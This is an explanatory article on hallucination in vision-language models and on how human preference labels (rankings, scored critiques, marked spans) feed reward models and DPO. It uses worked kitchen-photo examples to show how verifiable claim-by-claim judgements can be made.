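# Human preference labels for image and video answers: how to make a judgement checkable, and whether the labels reduce hallucination

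## Vision-language models, hallucination and preference labels

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and forms, and answer questions about video clips. The answers sometimes mention things the picture does not show, such as an extra person at a table or the wrong words on a sign, and researchers call these errors hallucinations. One remedy, borrowed from the training of text-only chatbots, is to have human raters compare, mark or correct a model's responses and then train the model on the resulting labels. How well this works for pictures depends a good deal on whether the raters checked the picture, which cannot be determined from a record of their choices alone.

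### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Inside the model, each token is a vector (a list of numbers), so a picture has to become vectors of the same kind before the model can use it.

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder, itself a neural network, divides the image into small patches and computes vectors that represent them. A projector, often a small network, converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts. The language model then processes the image vectors and the question's tokens as one sequence and generates the response token by token. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, call this design late fusion. They distinguish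 it from mid-fusion, where encoders feed a backbone that handles text and images jointly (as they classify Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5), and from early fusion, where a single network handles every kind of input without separate encoders. Dedicated vision encoders remain the dominant approach among the models they survey.

A video has many frames, and each frame is encoded as many vectors. Computation grows roughly with the square of the sequence length, so developers usually encode only frames sampled at intervals. The model receives no input from the time between those frames.

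*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases of training. Pre-training on image-caption pairs links image vectors to text vectors. Instruction tuning on example dialogues then teaches the model to answer questions in a suitable form. The last phase is alignment with human preferences, which most vision-language models still did not undergo in early 2025.

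### Why the text can part from the picture

The image's vectors affect the probability of each next token, but so do patterns the language model learned from text, such as kitchens having refrigerators and desks having keyboards. When the visual signal is weak, these patterns can determine the word, and the model has no step that compares the finished sentence with the image.

Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) measured this pull directly in *HalDec-Bench*. They took sentences that human raters had marked as true or false descriptions, paired each with a randomly drawn image so that the correct image could not help, and computed the likelihood Meta's Llama-4 model assigned to each sentence. The model assigned higher likelihoods to the false sentences. The trend was similar with the correct image.

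In a more drastic test, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without supplying any image. The test had 200 questions in 20 categories, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and most did so 90 to 100% of the time when given the extra instructions common in benchmark testing. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this "mirage" effect from hallucination because the model makes up the whole input rather than a detail within a real one.

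They also found that four frontier models kept, on average, 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on six visual benchmarks when the images were missing. This shows that many benchmark questions can be answered from their wording, though some of the retained accuracy presumably comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. The result doesn't tell us whether a model ignores an image it does have. *Mirage Probes* (2026) begins to test this by running each question twice, with and without the image, and comparing the two answers. The resulting label is only a proxy, since a model may use the image and give the same answer it gave without it.

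### What counts as a hallucination

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define hallucination as content that the image contradicts or does not support, including factual statements that nobody could confirm from the image. The definition concerns only correctness, so leaving out half the scene does not count as hallucination. Raters left hedged wording such as "it looks like" unmarked because the researchers want models to admit uncertainty.

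Saito and colleagues instead gave raters a third option, "unknown", for sentences about things too small to make out or not visible at all, such as a smell or the wind, and then excluded those sentences. Their dataset therefore leaves out a remark about a fresh breeze that the other dataset counts as an error.

An invented example shows the common types of hallucination. A photograph contains a white cat asleep under a kitchen table, two mugs beside the sink and an empty windowsill. A model's response is: "A grey cat sleeps on top of the kitchen table. Three mugs stand beside the sink, and a bowl of lemons sits on the windowsill."

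| Words in the response | What the photograph shows | Type of error | Label under Mickus and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bowl of lemons | an empty windowsill | object | invention |
| grey | a white cat | attribute | mischaracterization |
| three mugs | two mugs | count | miscounting |
| on top of the table | the cat is under it | relation | mischaracterization |

Each of these is a claim, the smallest part of a response that can be true or false on its own. The response also correctly claims that there is a cat, that it is asleep, and that there are mugs by the sink. A single verdict of "wrong" on the whole response would not record these true claims.

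Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* that early schemes for classifying errors covered only objects, attributes and relations. Later ones added miscounting and misread text, among others. Saito and colleagues use eight types. They would file the error about the cat's position under "location" and keep "relation" for cases such as an answer that says a man is riding a horse when he is standing next to it. Tallies of error types from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

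### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

The simplest label is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. The two responses form a preference pair, with one labelled chosen and the other rejected. $I$ denotes the image, $x$ the question, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.

One way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a network that takes the image, the question and a response and returns a single score $r(I,x,y)$. Training minimises the pairwise loss

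$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which one can interpret as the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. The loss depends only on this gap, so a single score has no meaning by itself. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, $\sigma$ gives 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Swapping the scores raises the loss to 1.17.

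Developers then train the vision-language model with reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. Without this penalty, the model can drift into strange text that happens to score well.

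Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. In the form that Yu and colleagues give for images, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right),$$

and training averages it over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$ given the image and the question. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the model from before this phase. The constant $\beta$, a positive number, sets how tightly the model stays tied to that copy: with a small $\beta$ it can move further before the loss levels off.

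This example uses the cat again, with $\beta = 0.1$ and made-up probabilities. The chosen response is "A white cat sleeps under the kitchen table" and the rejected one is "A grey cat sleeps on top of the kitchen table".

| | Log-probability, frozen copy | Log-probability, after some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (white, under) | −14 | −13 | +1 |
| Rejected (grey, on top) | −12 | −16 | −4 |

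The frozen copy gives the false sentence about seven times ($e^2$) the probability of the true one. At the start of training both changes are zero, so $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.693. After the changes in the table, the bracket equals $0.1 \times (1 - (-4)) = 0.5$, so $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622 and the loss falls to 0.474. The model now gives the true sentence about twenty times the probability of the false one.

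The loss would be the same if the chosen sentence had dropped to −15 and the rejected one to −18. The true description would then be less likely than before training, but the loss reflects only how much further the false one fell. mDPO, a variant Yu and colleagues describe, adds an anchoring term to counter this and a second term to counter a model's tendency to underuse the image.

### What changes when the answer is about a picture

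Neither formula includes a measure of truth. Each takes the labels "chosen" and "rejected" as given, and the model learns whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones over thousands of pairs.

A rater can often judge plain text fairly by reading it, though facts may need looking up. A response about an image must match that particular image as well as make sense and agree with general knowledge, a requirement Vázquez and colleagues call grounding. The rater must check each claim against the image, because false claims do not stand out in the text. In the cat example, the false description is longer, livelier and more specific than the one-line true one, and a hurried rater may well choose it. Measurements by Saito and colleagues suggest that this is not an isolated case, since the false sentences in their data were more plausible as text than the true ones. Preferring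 the false description would train the model towards the error that the labelling was meant to remove.

The first human-labelled sets for this purpose date from 2023. Fact-RLHF, which Yu and colleagues count as the first use of reinforcement learning from human feedback on a vision-language model, trained its reward model on 10,000 human-labelled samples. M-HalDetect provided about 16,000 fine-grained annotations, and RLHF-V used about 1,400 responses that people had corrected by hand. Objects made up 41.2% of the errors in the RLHF-V corrections and attributes only 10%, whereas Saito and colleagues find that attribute errors are the most common type for many of the models they tested. Models may have become better at naming objects, but differences in how the two studies classify errors could account for some of the shift. Larger sets followed in 2024 and 2025, and many projects turned to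 labels from a stronger model, or from the model being trained, to save the cost of human raters.

### How often models hallucinate about images in 2026

HalDec-Bench provides the most direct count of errors. Saito and colleagues had ten vision-language models describe photographs and illustrations in detail, and raters judged every sentence. According to the paper's table, GPT-5 was wrong in 6.5% of sentences and Gemini 3 Pro in 7.6%, although the paper's text gives 6.5% for Gemini too. ShareGPT, a captioning model from 2023, was wrong in 26.6%.

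GPT-5 hallucinated in 6.5% of its sentences and wrote about 4.5 sentences per image, so if errors fell independently, roughly one description in four would contain at least one false sentence. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because errors tend to cluster on difficult images: all the models did worse on illustrations and on pictures containing text. The 6.5% rate leaves out "unknown" sentences, so it is lower than it would be if every unsupported claim counted as an error. When the researchers re-examined 539 of the labelled sentences, they judged 97% of the labels correct. This is a good result overall, but a 3% labelling error is not small relative to a 6.5% hallucination rate.

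Mickus and colleagues studied five smaller open models, using images and questions that earlier researchers had picked to provoke mistakes. Even so, most annotations of the randomly drawn responses contained no marked error. Recent models hallucinate about images in a minority of responses, but often enough that a user who reads several descriptions should expect to see a hallucination.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in August and November 2025, and newer models have replaced both. The developers' safety reports are of limited use for estimating how often the newer models hallucinate about images. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the vision tests combine images with disallowed requests and measure whether the reply is safe, while the hallucination tests use past ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra makes substantially fewer such errors than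 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison doesn't give an error rate for claims about images. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model hallucinates factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. HalDec-Bench finds fewer errors in stronger models, so a rate below 6.5% for the newest ones would be unsurprising, but the Opus 5 result is a reason not to assume it.

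## What makes a judgement about an image or video verifiable

A judgement is verifiable when a second person with the same material and the same rules can repeat the check and confirm or overturn the verdict. Someone who disagrees with "The kettle is blue, so 'red kettle' is wrong" can look at the kettle's colour, but someone who disagrees with "This description is better" has nothing specific to check.

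A judgement about an image or video is verifiable when it meets six conditions: (1) the rater judges each claim separately; (2) the rater has enough material to decide each claim; (3) the rater names the region of the image, or the time in the video, that decides each claim; (4) the verdicts include "cannot be determined"; (5) written rules cover inference, outside knowledge and hedged wording; and (6) a second rater can repeat the check. This list is a synthesis of published practice, not a standard set by any one project.

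### One claim at a time

Suppose a response makes five true statements about an image and one false one. One rater calls it good because most of it is right, and another calls it bad because part of it is wrong. Both may have read the image correctly and disagree only about how much the error should count, but a single verdict on the whole response doesn't show this.

In *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to split responses into segments and segments into claims. People then labelled the claims for a benchmark called MHaluBench. A segment counts as hallucinated if any of its claims is, and a response counts as hallucinated if any of its segments is. This rule is severe, since a response with one error in twenty claims gets the same label as a response with twenty errors. But anyone who applies it to the same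 claim labels will get the same label for the response.

A sample item from SHEEP, the dataset by Mickus and colleagues, shows how marks can differ when raters choose their own units. A model had answered, in French, that a black sheep was grazing with its head down on the surrounding green lawn. Three raters marked the parts they considered wrong, and all labelled them "invention". One marked four short stretches, another marked two longer ones and the third marked the entire answer, although the instructions asked for the minimum number of characters that would need changing. Only the third rater's mark covers the green lawn. The marks don't show whether that rater thought the lawn was also missing from the image or rejected the answer as a whole.

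Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error. "A man in a red hat holds an umbrella" might become "a man wears a red hat" and "a man holds an umbrella". If one man wears the hat and another holds the umbrella, both claims are true even though the original sentence is false.

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) tested whether splitting sentences into facts helps models, rather than human raters, decide if a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. A language model split each sentence into the fewest facts that covered its meaning, replacing unclear pronouns with nouns and adding nothing. Judging each fact in isolation gave worse results than judging the whole sentence. When the judging model saw the facts together, as parts of one sentence, its best accuracy was 75.7%, against 75.4% for whole sentences. These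 two methods were almost equally accurate but disagreed on 2,367 of 17,901 test sentences, so they make different mistakes. Nearly two thirds of the sentences contained only one fact, which left little to split. Splitting could help more with a long description, but it could also remove more context. It seems sensible for raters to judge each claim separately with the full response in view.

### Material that decides the claim, and where to look in it

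Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, define the evidence for a spatial claim as the images or video together with the context needed to interpret them, such as the viewpoint, the time span and the frame of reference. "The lamp is to the left of the armchair" can be true from the camera's position and false for someone sitting in the chair, so two careful raters can disagree if they use different frames of reference. A rater who sees only eight still frames from a video cannot check a claim about what happened between them.

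Some claims have the opposite problem because a rater could settle them without looking at the image. In an audit for *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), people checked whether the claims in 250 training examples depended on the image and had one clear answer. About 2% of the claims failed, and fewer than 4% of the labels were wrong. But a model had generated those claims for training, and free-form descriptions probably contain more claims that would fail.

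Naming the region guards against accidental agreement. Two raters may both confirm that there is a mug in the picture while one is looking at a mug and the other at a jar. *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) therefore instructs the judge to check both whether the answer is correct and whether the box drawn on the image contains all the evidence needed, and an item passes only if it meets both conditions. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) uses a stricter version, in which the judge receives cropped regions and must find support in them for every claim, without relying on what is "typically" or "usually" the case. Both sets of instructions are for model judges, but a human rater could follow them unchanged.

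A box around the whole picture would always contain the evidence but wouldn't help a second rater find it. The annotation instructions in *RAVEC* (2026) require the annotator to pick one tight region, never the entire image or a broad half of it, or to mark the example as impossible to localise. A tight region works for a claim about a kettle but not for "there is no dog", which depends on every part of the picture. For an absence claim, it is useful to record the area the rater searched. For a contradicted claim, such as "red kettle" when the kettle is blue, the rater can record what the picture shows instead, as Vethiappan and colleagues do.

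### When the picture does not decide

Suppose a photograph shows a closed refrigerator and the response describes it as full. A rater who must choose between "true" and "false" can only guess. If two raters guess differently, their disagreement looks like carelessness, and whichever guess is kept enters the training data as a fact about the image.

Zhang and Lu use three verdicts: supported, contradictory and unknown. A contradictory verdict requires positive evidence against the claim, such as an explicit counter-fact or a relation that excludes the claimed one. A relation does not count as false just because it is missing from the evidence. The scoring instructions in *VisExMEM* (2026) instead leave out details that nobody could reasonably verify from the image.

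"Cannot be determined" is a verdict about the picture, so a second rater can check it. If the question is what a refrigerator contains, for example, the second rater can confirm that its door is closed. "Unsure" describes the rater's state of mind, which nobody else can check. Labelling forms sometimes don't distinguish the two clearly.

Many claims are neither plainly visible nor plainly unknowable, and judging them depends mostly on the written rules. In the examples Mickus and colleagues gave their raters, "This is a beach in Thailand" is an error when the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "this is a street in Paris" is acceptable when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background. "The man is a teacher" is an error unless the picture makes it very clear, for instance by showing him standing in front of a classroom of students. The rule seems to be that raters may use outside knowledge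 to recognise what they see, but the response may not add facts beyond that.

A marking rule can easily be read in two ways, as the rule on hedged wording shows. Mickus and colleagues exempt hedged wording from marking in their article, but their instructions tell raters to still judge the underlying claim. For "it looks like the man is a teacher", a rater who had read only the article might mark nothing, while one who followed the instructions would mark "teacher" if nothing in the picture suggested it.

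### What a second rater needs

To repeat a check, a second rater needs the claim, the region, the verdict, the rules and preferably a reason. In *VisExMEM* each claim gets a score, the relevant boxes and one explanatory sentence, such as "The dog is to the right of the cat, not to its left." A second rater can check this in seconds by looking at the two animals. Zhang and Lu keep a similar record for each pair of true and false claims, with the source facts, the edit that made the false version, the relevant evidence and the justification for the label.

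Many projects collect several independent verdicts and take the majority, as Chen and colleagues did for uncertain cases. But people who reach the same verdict may have relied on different evidence, and three people can overlook the same small error.

### Three published sets of verdict rules

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset for which raters sorted stretches of text into four classes. SHEEP and MHaluBench use different classes.

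| | M-HalDetect | SHEEP | MHaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible verdicts | accurate, inaccurate, analysis, unsure | five types of error, or no mark | hallucinatory, non-hallucinatory |
| Test for an error | the object is absent, the description is wrong, or the interpretation is implausible | the picture contradicts the claim or does not support it | the claim conflicts with the picture or with world knowledge |
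| Plausible interpretation | analysis | error, unless visible cues support it | non-hallucinatory if nothing conflicts with it |
| True fact from outside the picture | no explicit rule | generally an error | non-hallucinatory |
| Hedged claim | no explicit rule | leave the hedge unmarked, judge the claim | no explicit rule |

A rater who sees the same things in an image would have to give different verdicts under different labelling rules. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with two empty mugs beside the sink and nobody in view, and the response says "The family has just finished breakfast." This sentence is analysis under the M-HalDetect definitions, because it is a plausible interpretation that nothing in the image confirms. It is an error under SHEEP's rules, because the picture shows neither a family nor a breakfast. It is non-hallucinatory under MHaluBench's criteria, because it conflicts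 with neither the picture nor general knowledge.

The rules also differ on facts that the image doesn't show. A prompt that Chen and colleagues wrote for their automatic detector includes the claim "Samsung is a Korean company", paired with an image of a Samsung device. The claim is true, so it passes a test against world knowledge. A SHEEP rater would generally mark it, because the picture doesn't show where the company is from. A false claim of this kind would fail under both sets of rules, under the first because it is untrue and under SHEEP's because the picture doesn't support it.

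These choices affect training. To get one label per sentence, Gunjal and colleagues merged "unsure" into "inaccurate". They also tried using only two classes, counting "analysis" as "accurate". The resulting reward model tended to give analysis very high scores, which favoured responses with more subjective commentary and less objective description, so they used the model that kept analysis as a separate class.

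The best rules depend on the use. SHEEP's strict rules suit readers who cannot see the image and have to trust every word, while checking claims against world knowledge suits someone who wants to know a landmark's history. For a dataset that others will reuse, recording undetermined claims separately is safer, because users can easily merge them with another class later but would have to go back to the images to recover the distinction if it had not been recorded.

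### A kitchen photograph, claim by claim

The following example is invented. A photograph shows a kitchen with three chairs around a table and a white cat curled up beneath it with its eyes closed. A blue kettle stands on the stove. The refrigerator is shut, and there are no people in the frame. A model asked to describe the photograph gives this response:

"Three chairs stand around the table, and a white cat is asleep under it. A red kettle sits on the stove, and nobody is visible in the picture. The refrigerator is full, and the kitchen has a relaxed mood."

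| Claim | Region | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chairs stand around the table | the table and the floor around it | supported | a count finds three chairs |
| A white cat is under the table | the floor beneath the table | supported | the cat lies between the table legs |
| The cat under the table is asleep | the cat | supported | its eyes are closed and its body is curled up |
| A kettle is on the stove | the top of the stove | supported | a kettle stands on one burner |
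| The kettle on the stove is red | the kettle | contradicted | the kettle is blue |
| Nobody is visible in the picture | the whole picture | supported | a search of the full frame finds no person |
| The refrigerator is full | the refrigerator door | cannot be determined | the door is closed |
| The kitchen has a relaxed mood | none | cannot be determined | no visible detail would prove it wrong |

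The claims repeat "under the table" and "on the stove" so that a rater who reads one claim alone can tell which cat or kettle it refers to.

Three of the verdicts depend on the rules as well as on the picture. A cat with closed eyes may be awake, so "asleep" counts as supported only if the rules allow inference from visible cues. The absence claim is supported because it covers only what is visible. The verdict on "Nobody is home" would be "cannot be determined" without evidence from the other rooms. The mood claim would probably count as analysis under the M-HalDetect definitions. In a prompt for their detector, Chen and colleagues include a kitchen description that ends with a similar remark about the pleasant atmosphere. The sample output includes questions about a man's apron and position, but none about the atmosphere.

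### From verdicts to a preference

A second model describes the same photograph more briefly: "Three chairs stand around the table, and a kettle sits on the stove. Nobody is visible in the picture." The photograph supports all three claims. The longer response has five claims that the photograph supports, one that it contradicts and two that it neither supports nor contradicts. To build a preference pair, someone has to decide which response is better.

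One way is to score each response as

$$V = s - k\,c - m\,u,$$

where $s$, $c$ and $u$ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and undetermined claims. The weight $k$ is the cost of a contradicted claim, measured in supported claims, and $m$ is the cost of an undetermined one. The longer response scores $5 - k - 2m$ and the shorter one scores 3.

If a false claim cancels one true claim and undetermined claims carry no penalty ($k = 1$, $m = 0$), the longer response wins by 4 to 3. If undetermined claims carry the same penalty as false ones, in the spirit of SHEEP's rules ($k = m = 1$), the shorter response wins by 3 to 2. Both results use the same eleven verdicts, which a second rater can confirm by looking at the photograph. The photograph doesn't determine $k$ and $m$, however. Choosing them is a value judgement that depends on what the description is for.

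The formula also treats all true claims as equally useful, which they rarely are. Someone who wants to know where the cat is will find the shorter response useless, even if it is accurate. The score also depends on how a response is split into claims. If "a white cat is under the table" is split into two claims, one about position and one about colour, the longer response gains a point and the last comparison becomes a 3–3 tie.

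A project can write the weights and the splitting rule into its instructions, so that two raters with the same verdicts prefer the same response overall, although the weights are still somebody's choice. If the instructions leave the weighing to each rater, the label mixes what the rater saw with what the rater values, and the two cannot be separated afterwards unless the project also keeps the claim verdicts.

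### What a program can check, and what nobody can

Counts and locations are the easiest claims to hand to a program, provided it has something to compare them with. If a reference list for the kitchen photograph contains three chairs, checking "three chairs" is a matter of comparing two numbers. For a region, the usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}(P,Q) = \frac{\text{area of the overlap of } P \text{ and } Q}{\text{total area that } P \text{ and } Q \text{ cover together}}$$

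Intersection over union (IoU) ranges from 0, when two boxes don't overlap, to 1, when they coincide. Suppose that on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, the reference box around a kettle spans 600 to 700 horizontally and 400 to 500 vertically, and a rater's box spans 620 to 720 and 410 to 510. Each box has an area of 10,000. Their overlap is 80 wide and 90 high, an area of 7,200, so together they cover 20,000 − 7,200 = 12,800. The IoU is 7,200 / 12,800, or about 0.56, so the rater's box passes the common threshold of 0.5.

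Another rater draws a 300 by 300 box around the whole stove, with the kettle's reference box entirely inside it. The overlap is 10,000 and the combined area is 90,000, so the IoU is 0.11. The box fails on IoU but would pass the containment check in *From Illusion to Intention*, because it contains all the evidence. IoU rewards precision, so it may be too strict for a project that only needs to send a second rater to the right part of the picture.

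A high IoU doesn't make the verdict right either, because a rater can box a blue kettle perfectly and still call it red. Vethiappan and colleagues report that their system's top-ranked box reached an IoU of 0.5 in 83.7% of cases. They point out that people drew the reference boxes for phrases in image captions, not for the evidence behind the claims being tested, so the figure only approximates how often the system found the right evidence.

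Without a reference list, a program has to find the objects itself, and it can be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe one case in which a model relied on incorrect evidence from a tool and reached the wrong verdict. In another, the evidence was correct, but the model did not change its original, incorrect verdict.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that either outlines the described object in the image or rejects the description and gives a reason. It was right 99.3% of the time on simple questions about whether a randomly chosen object is present. On real model-written descriptions, which averaged 16 words and mixed objects with attributes and relations, it agreed with the majority verdict of three people 62.5% of the time. Another program that accepted nearly every description scored 49.9%, so this is a modest result. GPT-4o, released in 2024, reached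 68.3% when it also had to explain its decisions. Newer models may well do better, but the gap between the two tasks suggests that accuracy at spotting objects is a poor guide to accuracy at checking whole descriptions.

A person who looks at the right part of the image is still a more obvious judge than a program for claims such as "the cat is asleep" or "the kettle is red". Neither can tell from the image whether the refrigerator is full or the mood is relaxed. A second photograph with the refrigerator door open would settle the first question, but more photographs would not settle the second unless the rules first stated which visible signs count as relaxed.

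## Choosing what raters record: rankings, scores, marked spans or corrections

Checking every claim against a named region, as in the kitchen example, is slow, and raters for the best-known training sets are given less demanding tasks. They rank whole responses, score them and write reasons, mark spans of text, or rewrite the parts that are wrong.

Suppose a rater notices that a response mentions a red kettle when the photograph shows a blue one. A ranking records only that the rater preferred the other response. With a score, the rater takes off one level and may mention the kettle in the written reason. A marked span identifies the word "red" as the error. A correction changes "red" to "blue", so it also records what the picture shows.

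### Ranking

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 comparisons to train the model LLaVA-RLHF. They took existing conversations about images and had their model write the last answer twice, sampling words randomly enough that the two versions differed.

The rater looks at the image, reads the conversation and both answers, and decides which answer has fewer hallucinations. The rater judges which is more helpful or less incorrect only if the two tie. The instructions describe this order as putting honesty before helpfulness.

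Ranking is cheap. The paper's introduction puts the cost at $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison, and an appendix puts it at $5,000 including trials. The raters were 28 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace who had passed a five-question test. They labelled about 540 items each on average, but half labelled 278 or fewer and one labelled 4,006. If the average is right, that person made roughly a quarter of all the judgements, and the model learned a good deal from their habits.

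Ranking also covers qualities that raters can't attribute to a particular word. If a response leaves out a cat in the image, raters have no false phrase to mark, but they can still prefer a response that mentions the cat.

The main weakness of a ranking is that it applies to the whole response. Sun and colleagues gave their raters an example with two descriptions of a busy street. According to the explanation, the first description has errors about an Apple store and parked vehicles, and the second has an error about an umbrella that nobody is holding. The second wins because it has fewer errors. That verdict is reasonable, but training on it makes all of the winning text more likely, including the error about the umbrella.

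Another of their examples is about a cat on a couch. The label marks response 1 as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation below it describes a mistake about the cat's paws in response 1 and none in response 2. Perhaps someone swapped the numbers when preparing the material. The slip is visible only because this example came with an explanation. The raters' own choices had no explanations, so the same slip in the 10,000 comparisons would look like any other label.

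Sun and colleagues used the pairwise loss given earlier to train a reward model on the comparisons, then used that model for reinforcement learning. The reward model agreed with 65% of held-out human choices, close to the 69% agreement between raters. In early trials it sometimes missed hallucinations, which the researchers attribute to poor matching of text to images in the model they built it from.

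To fix this, LLaVA-RLHF gave the reward model extra text to read. For photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, this text was five captions written by people. For some other questions, it was a human-written explanation of the correct answer. In the paper's illustration, the model looks at a blurry sign and answers "American Fast Food", while the captions mention Javier's Tacos and Mexican fast food. A reward model with access to the captions can give this answer a low score even if it can't read the sign. The factual checking in LLaVA-RLHF therefore came partly from existing captions, not only from the comparisons.

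### Scores with written reasons

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, asked much more of their raters. They grouped 10 million examples by image similarity and sampled about 30,000 questions. The sample included 9,575 image questions with long answers, 12,063 with short answers and 2,125 with multiple-choice answers, plus 4,235 video questions and 1,999 safety questions. Four strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the image questions, and three models answered the video questions.

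Raters score each response on three five-level scales: faithfulness to the picture, helpfulness and ethics. They briefly explain their scores, then rank all the responses and explain the ranking. More than 50 raters worked for two months, supported by eight specialists who checked samples and sent poor work back.

A long-answer image question takes over eight minutes on average according to the paper's main text, and six according to an appendix. For the 9,575 questions of this kind, that comes to between 960 and 1,280 hours. Ranking four responses without ties yields six preference pairs, and the whole set has over 120,000 pairs, or about four per question. These pairs aren't independent. Each of the four responses appears in three pairs, so a rater who misreads one response can get half of the six wrong.

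The written reason is the part a second person can check. "The kettle is blue, not red" sends the checker to the stove, whereas a rating of "moderately accurate" doesn't send anyone anywhere. The faithfulness scale itself has two problems:

- Neighbouring levels overlap. A response is "partially inaccurate" if it is mostly correct but gets some details wrong, and "moderately accurate" if it is generally accurate with minor errors. A description with one wrong kettle fits both.
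- The top level, "highly accurate", requires useful additional details as well as precision. A short response in which every word is true can therefore miss the top mark for accuracy because it is short.

When the responses tie because all are poor, the rater writes a correct answer, which becomes the chosen one. When all are equally good, the rater makes a bad version by picking a wrong option for a multiple-choice question or adding false information to a long text. Both steps produce preference pairs from questions that would otherwise yield none. However, the planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, which tend to sound plausible. A training set with many planted errors could teach a model to avoid mistakes it rarely makes.

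In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare the human labels with rankings that GPT-4o produced under the same criteria. In one case, a geometry question asks for the length of a side but doesn't give enough information to find it. GPT-4o still ranked the answers and put a wrong one from Qwen2-VL at the top, while the human rater noted that the question had no solution. In another, a question asks about something that does not appear in the high-resolution image, and several models answered anyway. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't give an error rate, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. They do show that free text is useful, because a rater who can only pick a winner can't report that a question can't be answered.

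#### How training uses the reasons

The ratings themselves appear in neither of the reward model's losses, which use the order of the responses and the written reasons. The reward model has two outputs. One writes a critique of a response, and the other reads the image, the question, the response and a critique $c$ and returns a score. Training minimises the sum of a loss for writing the critique, which is the usual next-token loss on the reference text, and a pairwise loss on the scores:

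$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w,c_w) - r(I,x,y_l,c_l)\big).$$

During training, the model computes the score from the reference critique, so early mistakes in its own critiques don't affect the score. When the model is in use, it has to write the critique itself.

The raters' notes were accurate but terse. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand them, with instructions to add nothing speculative. They measured how often the reward model ordered every pair for a test question correctly. Without critiques, this figure was around 50%. Training on the raters' own notes improved it by 5%, and training on the expanded notes improved it by 17%.

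When the reward model received the human notes at test time instead of writing its own, the figure rose to about 90%. This may be because finding the errors is harder than scoring an answer once they are found. But a note such as "the answer is incorrect" states the verdict, so the model probably got some pairs right by reading the rater's conclusion. The test set was also small, with 170 pairs.

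The reward model then adjusts the DPO loss. For each pair, the gap $\delta$ between its two scores sets the constant $\beta$:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big).$$

With the paper's default values, $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $w = k = 0.5$, a narrow gap of 0.2 gives a $\beta$ of 0.105 and a wide gap of 4 gives 0.143. At the start of training, a pair's effect on the model is proportional to $\beta$, so the pair with the wide gap has about 37% more effect. Zhang and colleagues keep $\beta$ from falling below its starting value, so a pair still affects training when the reward model scores the answer the rater rejected higher.

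### Marked spans

M-HalDetect had raters mark spans of text instead of comparing pairs or giving ratings. Gunjal and colleagues had InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, describe each of 4,000 COCO photographs four times, which gave 16,000 responses. Ten raters, who had each scored at least 85% on a training course, saw an image with its four descriptions and assigned stretches of text to the four verdict classes listed in the previous section.

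A span label shows where the error is, and raters need only one response to mark it. Unlike rankings, span labels can also be used to calculate the share of words that are wrong or to derive a label for each sentence. Gunjal and colleagues derived sentence labels by counting a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was.

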